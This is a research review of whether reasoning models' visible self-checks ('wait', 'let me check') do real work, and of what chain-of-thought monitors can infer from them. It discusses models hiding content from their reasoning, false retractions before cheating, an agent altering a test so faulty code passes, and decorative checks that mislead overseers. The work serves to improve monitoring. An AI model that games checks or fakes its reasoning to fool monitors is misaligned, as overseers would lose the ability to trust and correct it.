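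A probability of 0.3 is a low threshold for calling a model "committed", though the agreement figures changed little at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where the model has settled on a wrong one. An intervention by Li and colleagues gave more convincing evidence. Replacing the text of confabulated steps with other material changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. Cutting a trace at a confabulated step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random one, but this is weaker evidence because a random cut will often fall before the model has worked out its answer.

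Zhai (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut steps from the end of correct reasoning traces, made the model answer at once, and measured the largest share of steps that could be cut with the answer still right. For four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, that share was between 61% and 93%. In six of the eight combinations, the typical trace needed only its first step. But because the measure uses the largest cut that works, a lucky guess after one step counts as enough, even if the model would answer wrongly after two. The measure also covers only correct traces, so it leaves out those where the model was still wrong at the end and needed more checking.

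### Altering one step at a time

Rather than ask when the answer becomes readable, Zhao and colleagues test whether each sentence affects it. To read the model's confidence in its original answer, they cut the trace right after the sentence and append "The final result is". They alter numbers by adding random offsets of up to 3. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes in confidence, one measured with the earlier steps intact and one with those altered too:

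TTS = ½ ( |P(original step, intact context) − P(altered step, intact context)| + |P(original step, altered context) − P(altered step, altered context)| )

If altering a step moves the probability from 0.98 to 0.97 in the intact trace and from 0.40 to 0.35 in the altered one, the changes are 0.01 and 0.05, and the score is their average, 0.03. The first change indicates whether the answer needs the step, and the second indicates whether the step can support the answer when the others no longer do. Because the score depends only on the size of the changes, a step that misleads the model scores as highly as one that helps it by the same amount.

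Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or below. On mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps met this definition, compared with about 35% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super. The threshold is strict, since steps scoring below 0.03 behaved much like steps scoring zero in a related test. The step in the example above would therefore be borderline.

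The score does identify steps that a model can do without. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super's steps left its accuracy largely intact, while deleting high-scoring ones soon ruined it. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces shortened this way, and it became more concise with no loss of accuracy on held-out problems. Their reported token counts fell by a third, from 732 to 488, though they describe the reduction as 66%.

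Most of the decorative steps were calculations, and some were self-checks. In one trace, a model works out that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and gets the same result to more decimal places. Every sentence of this check scores below 0.005. If the model had relied on the check, changing the numbers in it should have lowered the model's confidence somewhat, so the check seems to be decorative.

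### When a working check scores zero

Other low scores are harder to interpret. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes what it calls a redundancy bound: if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, each sufficient alone, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them. The paper concedes that the model's reasoning would then appear decorative even if it really reasons along every route. Similarly, if someone adds up a bill three times, removing any one of the sums wouldn't change the total, but that wouldn't show that none of the sums was a check.

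Zhao and colleagues partly deal with this by altering the earlier steps as well, which should disable the earlier routes, but they alter only numbers. In their example of a decorative check by Nemotron3-Nano, the model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then verifies it. Altering the check changes the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps are altered too. However, the text before the check already ends in "cot *x*", which contains no digits to alter, so the model could just copy it.

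The method is least suited to reflection markers. "Wait, let me check that" has no numbers to alter, so Zhao and colleagues delete the sentence instead, then make the model answer immediately. If the phrase works at all, it works by leading the model to write a check next. The test prevents that check, so the phrase is almost guaranteed a low score. The score is much better suited to the calculation that follows the phrase. Finding out what "wait" itself does would require deleting it and letting the model continue from there many times.

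The self-checks that models ignored are the study's strongest evidence of performative deliberation, because following them would have fixed a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues got models to use about half of these checks at best by adjusting the hidden states of the ignored check at a single layer. They added the difference between the average hidden states of steps with very high scores and those of steps with a score of zero.

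The adjustment may have worked without making the model check its reasoning. In another test, the same adjustment made a Qwen model follow errors planted in a step it had previously disregarded, in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random adjustment of the same size. It also greatly increased the model's attention to that step. The adjustment seems to make a model rely on a passage whether or not the passage is right, while re-examination requires the model to distinguish right passages from wrong ones.

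### Steering reflection itself

Other researchers have looked for a direction in the hidden states that makes a model reflect more or less. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, divided traces into paragraphs and labelled as reflection those with phrases like "Wait" or "Let me check". They then took the difference between the average hidden states at the start of the two kinds:

*d* = mean(reflection paragraphs) − mean(other paragraphs)

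At the start of each new paragraph, a program adds λ*d* to the hidden states, which makes reflection rarer when λ is negative and more common when it is positive. The table shows the effect of λ = −0.96, the strongest reported suppression.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.1% → 88.3% | −48.5% | 86.0% → 82.1% | −31.6% |
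| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 95.2% → 95.1% | −43.2% | 91.4% → 89.2% | −32.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.5% → 96.4% | −32.4% | 93.1% → 92.7% | −20.9% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that much reflection is redundant, especially in stronger models, but the Llama model's reflection clearly wasn't all redundant. Suppressing it lowered the model's accuracy by 6.8 points on MATH-500 questions that it normally solved 50% to 80% of the time, and by 3.2 points on those it nearly always solved. Accuracy barely fell on the hardest questions, which is consistent with the low repair shares on AIME.

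They also argue that uncertainty triggers reflection. In the Llama model, paragraphs followed by a reflection had an average entropy of 0.73, moderately higher than the 0.60 for other paragraphs. As further evidence, they predicted whether the answer was right from the hidden states' positions along the reflection direction at the end of the trace. This gave an AUROC of 0.85 for the 14-billion-parameter model but only 0.56 for QwQ. The link to uncertainty is therefore very weak in QwQ, the one model of the three that DeepSeek had not fine-tuned on R1's traces.

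Zhu and colleagues built a similar direction from the hidden states just before "wait" and compared steering along it with budget forcing, which appends "Wait". Steering raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model that seldom reflects, from 44.8% to 56.8%. Forcing raised it to 46.0% and used more tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces scored 92.7% without either method, 93.5% with steering and 93.1% with forcing. A direction taken from science questions worked nearly as well on mathematics.

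Extra length can't explain why steering beat forcing in the Qwen model, but steering may change more than reflection. According to *Reflection Steering* (2026), a direction found by simple subtraction also contains signals of reasoning in general. The paper's method removes the part of those signals that can be measured, and the paper describes the separation as only partial. A model steered this way might therefore do better because it works more carefully from the start.

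Yan and colleagues found their direction with a list of phrases and Zhu and colleagues found theirs with one word, so both directions may represent a tendency to write reflective text, whether or not the model checks its answer. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to errors by starting from deliberately flawed reasoning, but it contrasts instructions that prompt the model to reflect with instructions that don't. Finding a direction for re-examination would require contrasting checks that caught a planted error with checks that missed it.

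### Doubt that never reaches the text

A model can also show the reverse of performative doubt, writing confidently while its hidden states contain signs of an error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of a trace to predict whether the answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.95. Yet when asked, the model rated its confidence at an average of 4.87 out of 5 for right traces and 4.55 for wrong ones, and hardly any of the traces contained hedging.

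After the first step, the probe already had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues call this gap concealment and say that the model knows from the start whether it will succeed. More likely, the early signal mostly reflects how hard the question is, since the model may not yet have made an error to be aware of.

To control for difficulty, they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In most of the ordinary models they tested, wrong attempts still scored clearly higher on the probe, though each comparison used at most about two dozen problems. In the one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter relative of R1, wrong attempts scored slightly lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts, so the test was weak. Still, it remains unproven that the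 kind of model that writes "wait" can detect its errors and not just a problem's difficulty.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. Choosing whichever of 12 attempts had the lowest error score gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Asking the model to revise the attempts that the probe flagged didn't help. Even when the researchers requested revisions only for answers that were wrong, accuracy rose by one point. Blending in hidden states from correct attempts reduced the 3B model's accuracy to zero in one setting.

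They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can reveal errors but can't be used to fix them. The failed blending is poor evidence for this because it wrecked the model's output, so it tested nothing specific to errors. One result points the other way. Subtracting the error direction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 33% to 47%, although the percentages fit a set of 15 problems, which would make that a gain of two problems. The revision test is more informative because the models still couldn't find the mistake when they had a readable sign of error and were explicitly asked to look again.

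## What a monitor can infer from a reflective style

A monitor usually sees only a model's text. On easy questions, a probe can detect the model's answer much earlier than the text reveals it. A monitor can read the text for evidence of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test, count reflection markers as a sign of doubt, or treat the answer as more reliable because the trace seems to contain checks. Performative deliberation does little harm to a monitor that reads for content, but it can mislead one that counts markers, and it directly undermines one that relies on visible checks.

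### Reading for content

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when systems reason in human language, overseers can read the traces for a chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They caution that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that developers' choices could weaken the method, so they recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

If an agent writes that it will change a test so that its faulty code passes, that sentence is evidence of misbehaviour whether or not a "wait" elsewhere in the trace led to a real check. The exception is a false retraction, since a model might write "Wait, that would be cheating" and then cheat anyway, just as the models that Zhao and colleagues tested sometimes wrote a correct check and ignored it. A monitor therefore needs to compare any retraction in the trace with what the model does afterwards.

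Reading a trace for its content should work best when a model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cite earlier work suggesting that traces tend to be faithful in such cases. Newer models seem to need written reasoning less often. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, conclude that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

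According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing has less need for written checks, so more of the checks it does write are probably decorative.

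The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving out of their reasoning content they are told to omit, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that monitoring this reasoning would get harder as models become more intelligent, partly because reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes.

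When models have more control over their traces, not all monitoring is weakened equally. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared how well 12 models could add text, change their style or suppress content on request with how well a monitor could read their traces, and found that the relation depended on both the kind of control and the monitor's task. The tasks, from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues, test whether a trace reveals an outside influence on the response, the steps a problem requires, or some property of the final response. None directly tests whether a check in the trace was real.

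### Sensitivity and criterion

A monitor that counts markers uses them as an alarm for errors. Signal detection theory separates an alarm's sensitivity from its criterion. Sensitivity is how well the alarm distinguishes cases with a problem from cases without one. The criterion is how much evidence it takes to set the alarm off. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast may have high sensitivity, but its criterion is too low for a kitchen.

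Both can be calculated from the hit rate *H*, the share of errors that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of correct cases that do:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is 0 if the alarm is as likely to go off without an error as with one. The criterion, *c*, falls as the alarm becomes more likely to go off both with and without an error.

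Kou and colleagues applied these measures to their injected-error test, in which a model continues two copies of the same opening steps, one of which contains a planted arithmetic error. They compared the OLMo-3 base model with the version trained by zero-RL.

| OLMo-3 version | "Wait" after a planted error | "Wait" after correct steps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
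| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Training made "wait" a better indicator of errors, but it also made the model more likely to write the word when nothing was wrong. When Kou and colleagues also counted "hmm", "actually" and similar words, sensitivity after training was 1.09, lower than for "wait" alone.

A monitor needs to know the reverse probability, which is how likely an error is once the word has appeared. That also depends on *e*, the share of steps that are wrong:

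P(error | "wait") = eH / (eH + (1 − e)F)

Suppose 5% of steps are wrong. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 contain an error, and the trained model writes "wait" after about 37 of them. It also writes "wait" after about 241 of the 950 correct steps. Only 37 of the 278 "waits", or about 13%, therefore follow an error, compared with 11% for the base model. Despite the large gain in sensitivity, a single "wait" is only slightly stronger evidence of an error. A monitor can infer more from the word's absence than it could with the base model, because the risk of an error without a "wait" is 1.8% for the trained model and 3.4% for the base.

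A reviewer who inspected only the steps followed by "wait" would read 28% of the trace and find 74% of the errors. The word is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but it is a poor basis for rejecting a step. It is stronger evidence of an error on harder work, where more steps are wrong. If 30% of steps are wrong, a step followed by "wait" has a 55% chance of being wrong.

These figures are probably optimistic for real traces because the errors were planted. A model that makes a mistake because it misunderstood something may repeat the misunderstanding when it looks again, so it may be less likely to notice the mistake.

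### Scoring a whole trace for doubt

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, use words to estimate whether a model's final answer is right. They count hedges, such as "maybe" and "not sure", and verification phrases, such as "let me check". They then calculate:

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (verification phrases + 1)

The idea is that a hedge expresses doubt and a verification phrase shows the model acting on that doubt, so a high ratio of hedges to verification phrases suggests that the model has left doubts unresolved.

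In a test of seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, 1,384 of 5,455 traces contained no hedges. Of those, 96.1% ended in a right answer, compared with about 80% of all traces. Traces with at least one hedge were therefore right about 75% of the time. A complete lack of hedges is thus fairly strong evidence that an answer is right, but a hedge is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Much of this difference is probably due to question difficulty, since easy questions call for little hedging.

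Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 hedge-free traces that had been marked wrong and judged only 8 to be real errors, which would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. They attributed the rest to faulty marking or ambiguous questions. But they didn't re-examine the traces marked correct, where faulty marking could have hidden errors, so 99.4% may be too high.

The test is far more useful for some models than for others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedges in 53.3% of its traces, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote none in only seven traces (0.9%), four of which were right. The researchers had only summaries of both models' reasoning, and summaries can easily omit hedges.

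For the remaining traces, Pandey and colleagues combined the ratio with the confidence the model states when asked, which gave an AUROC of 0.76. Across all traces, including those without hedges, this combination averaged 0.79, compared with 0.75 for stated confidence alone. Combining stated confidence with trace length instead gave 0.78, which wasn't statistically significantly different from 0.79. Trace length may therefore provide much of the same information as the words.

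Performative checks would distort the ratio of hedges to verification phrases. A trace with six hedges and one verification phrase scores 6/(1+1) = 3. If the model adds "let me check" four more times without checking anything, the score falls to 6/(5+1) = 1 and the answer looks more reliable. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but have not tested how much it matters in practice.

### When training shortens the trace

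Penalising length can also make a count of reflection words misleading. When Deng and colleagues rewarded a model for short responses, it used reflection words much less often on grade-school problems and its accuracy fell by almost six points. A monitor that treated the lack of such words as a sign of confidence would have trusted the model more after it became less accurate.

Shortening can also remove useful content. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that a monitor can work only if the trace and the output share some mutual information. Shared information isn't sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract it or may misapply it.

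*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to restore some of the monitorability lost when reasoning traces are shortened. After ordinary training, an added stage rewards the model for traces that are informative about its own output. The reward uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. Monitoring improved in all three models tested, including one whose traces had become harder to monitor through compression and two with other kinds of damage.

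This reward should discourage text unrelated to the output, but it doesn't seem to require real checks. A model could presumably earn a high reward by stating its answer early and plainly, then adding a "let me verify" that tests nothing, because its trace would still predict the output very well.

### Judging a step by its text

A more capable monitor could ignore word counts and judge whether each check matters. Du and colleagues tested how well language models can do this. They define the importance of a step by its advantage:

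advantage = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before it)

They estimated each probability by having the model generate 50 separate continuations from that point. A step counted as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry trace, the model writes "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and says it will check again. The chance of reaching its final answer, which is correct, doesn't change. Later it writes "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", finds a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues say that the two self-checks look equally important from the text alone. This slightly underestimates a careful reader, because the second check names a specific place to look. A monitor might reasonably give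 more weight to self-checks that are specific in this way.

But their broader results are discouraging. Only about 2% of steps were consequential in the main test, which used a small Qwen model with its long reasoning mode switched off. The best judge without special training, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Fine-tuning helped much more with wrong answers than with right ones. Of the 0.5% of steps that the fine-tuned judges rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, but only 8% to 16% in responses with right answers.

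Part of that gap may have arisen because the consequential step was easier to spot in responses with wrong answers. In those responses, it was often the step where the model stated its answer, while in responses with right answers the judges had to find the step where the model worked something out.

Advantage, like the score Zhao and colleagues use, measures influence on the outcome, so it can miss real checks. A judge that rated a thorough check of a correct sum as important would score lower here, even though it had correctly recognised re-examination.

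The danger was clearer when Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model a hint about the expected answer to questions of moral judgement. The share of responses with at least one step that made much difference to the verdict fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. Even in responses without such a step, a reader would still see the model weighing the case.

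Language models used as judges can also get the direction of a trend wrong. Kou and colleagues took 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and its final zero-RL version and asked a panel of people to agree on which ones revised earlier work. When the human labels were weighted to represent all sentences, the share of revisions was 1.3% in the base model and 15.9% after training. One language model's labels gave 26.0% and 12.9%, a fall instead of a large rise. Another's gave 1.5% and 12.9%, close to the human figures.

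The usual check on a judge, its agreement with human labels, would hardly have revealed this mistake. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge that reversed the trend scored 0.64 and the other scored 0.71. Both gave the same figure for the trained version, so the mistake came from how readily one judge saw revisions in the base model's text. The human percentages are rough because they come from only 60 sentences, but the disagreement about the base model is too large to ignore.

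### Work that looks checked

Many organisations now have one language model approve or reject another's work, often giving it an account of how the work was done. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that claims of careful checking made some overseer models too suspicious, rather than too trusting as one would expect.

Five language models received 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that must meet several criteria. Each recommendation either met every criterion or broke exactly one, in which case a review on screen always showed the problem. For instance, an assistant asked for a restaurant that suits a budget might recommend one where a reviewer complains about an $80 meal for two.

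The recommendation came with no trace, a four-step summary, a walkthrough of every criterion, or the same walkthrough plus a claim to have re-examined one criterion in particular. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the criterion it violated, so the claim was false. Chen and colleagues also varied whether each review carried the name of the restaurant it described. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

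The false claims didn't hide the errors. Overseers rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no trace and 100% when they saw the fullest one, and they nearly always named the criterion at fault. But they also rejected more of the right recommendations.

| Overseer | Right answers rejected, reviews unlabelled (no trace → fullest trace) | Right answers rejected, reviews labelled |
|---|---|---|
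| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No clear change |

Average accuracy among overseers with unlabelled reviews fell from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 2.42 without a trace and 2.68 with the fullest one, while the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The overseers could tell good work from bad about as well as before, but they rejected work more readily.

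Some of the suspicion was justified, because an overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a complaint was about when the reviews had no names on them. About 60% of the reasons given for wrong rejections mentioned this problem, and none did once the reviews were labeled. Even with labels, though, rejections by the three susceptible models rose when the trace was fuller. Many of the remaining rejections treated a criterion as failed because no review positively confirmed it, perhaps because a longer list of claims gave the overseer more to find unproven.

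Reported confidence did not help identify the worst mistakes. Qwen3-Next-80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected an answer and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

The experiment is a good test of how a claim to have checked affects an overseer who can see the evidence. It doesn't test whether such a claim can hide an error the overseer can't see, because every error was on screen. Overseers also caught nearly all errors without seeing a reasoning trace, so a trace could hardly help. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes new research that suggests monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A monitor of long calculations, with no simple way to verify each result, is closer to that situation than to the restaurant tasks.

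The traces were also templates that the researchers filled in. They contained no false starts and no "wait", and they read more like an audit form than a model thinking. An overseer might respond quite differently to a trace in which a model appears to doubt itself and recover. The study does show that a description of checking can change an overseer's verdict even when the answer and the evidence stay the same.

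Whether a detailed trace is worth adding depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an overseer reviews 500 right and 500 wrong recommendations at the average rates for unlabelled reviews. Adding the trace would prevent 7 missed errors and cause 105 extra false rejections. By this estimate, it is worth adding only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false rejection.

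### Training a model to report its working answer

One can train a model to report its state instead of inferring that state from its style. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) taught two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, to write special markers called behaviour cues. One cue introduces the answer the model would give if it had to stop now. The others signal whether the model will continue reasoning or stop.

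To make the training data, the researchers cut existing traces after every step and had the model answer immediately, as in early answering. They inserted these working answers into the traces only where the answer had changed, then fine-tuned the model on the result. Prompting a model to use the cues didn't work, and neither did reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models did at least as well as before on competition mathematics and two kinds of text-based game.

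The cues can make confirmatory reflection easy for a monitor to recognise. If a model reports 408 as its working answer and then writes "Wait, let me check" several times without reporting a new one, the monitor can infer that the answer hasn't changed. Cui and colleagues trained a second model to determine when to stop the reasoning, using only the sequence of working answers and the number of lines between them. It cut up to 50% of the wasted tokens on the mathematics problems.

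In a game where the player must avoid hazards, a program that recognised unsafe moves almost perfectly monitored one model's reasoning. If the reasoning ended in an unsafe move, the program replaced it with the latest safe move the model had reported earlier, or with no move. A safe move was available in over 80% of such cases, and the model's success rate rose from 46% to 96%. Much of this gain must have come from the program's near-perfect rules. When a language model had to recognise the unsafe moves instead, it was unreliable with the cues and generally worse without them.

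A cue can lose its link to behaviour, just as "wait" can. When the researchers replaced a stop cue with a continue cue on the mathematics problems, the Qwen model produced another working answer in only 30.9% of cases, and the answer was never different. Other models responded in much the same way to a forced "Wait". Cui and colleagues describe the cues as strong learned tendencies that a model is not guaranteed to follow.

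A working answer reported in the trace is a better cue than a reflection marker because a developer can test it. They can cut the trace at that answer, make the model respond immediately, and see whether the two answers agree. But a working answer can't show whether a check was real, since a genuine check of a right answer and an empty check both leave the answer unchanged.

### Calibrating on each checkpoint

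Kou and colleagues recommend calibrating any interpretation of reflection markers on the specific checkpoint being monitored. Their test doesn't need access to hidden states, but it does need a model that will continue a partly written solution and show its full trace, so it can't be run on a service that returns only a summary.

A monitor's false-alarm rate has to be measured at the settings in actual use, because a rate measured at one temperature could be badly wrong at another. At the test's usual temperature of 1.0, the OLMo-3 model trained by zero-RL wrote "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, which makes the choice of tokens less random, it wrote the word 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit. The base model wrote it about 5 times per 1,000 tokens at both temperatures. Rates measured on mathematics also may not carry over to other subjects.

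The number of test cases also matters. With 200 pairs of solutions and the rates found for OLMo-3, the ratio of hits to false alarms would be uncertain by roughly a quarter in either direction. At an error rate of 5%, a "wait" could then mean anything from an 11% to a 16% chance of an error. That is precise enough to decide which steps to review first, but detecting small changes between checkpoints would require many more pairs.

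Arithmetic slips are convenient for testing because they are easy to plant, but misread questions and false assumptions may matter more to a monitor. Testing for those requires someone to find errors in the model's own traces and mark where they occur. The test should also record whether the model repairs the error, since an error the model flags but fails to fix calls for a different response from one it fixes. The monitor also needs an estimate of how often the model's steps are wrong in real use, because the hit and false-alarm rates alone don't give the probability that a given step is wrong.

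Pandey and colleagues use 90 traces per model for calibration. These traces show which hedges and verification phrases a model prefers and how often it uses them, but nobody has marked the answers as right or wrong. If further training broke the link between hedging and error but left the vocabulary unchanged, the traces wouldn't show it.

It is hard to say in advance how often to repeat the test, because the effect of training varies. Zero-RL nearly doubled the sensitivity of OLMo-3's reflection markers as a group, from 0.57 to 1.09. Where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on traces, sensitivity rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter one. An update may make little difference, but a developer can find that out only by running the test again. If the monitor is itself a language model, it also needs repeated testing,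 including a count of how much sound work it rejects with and without the trace.
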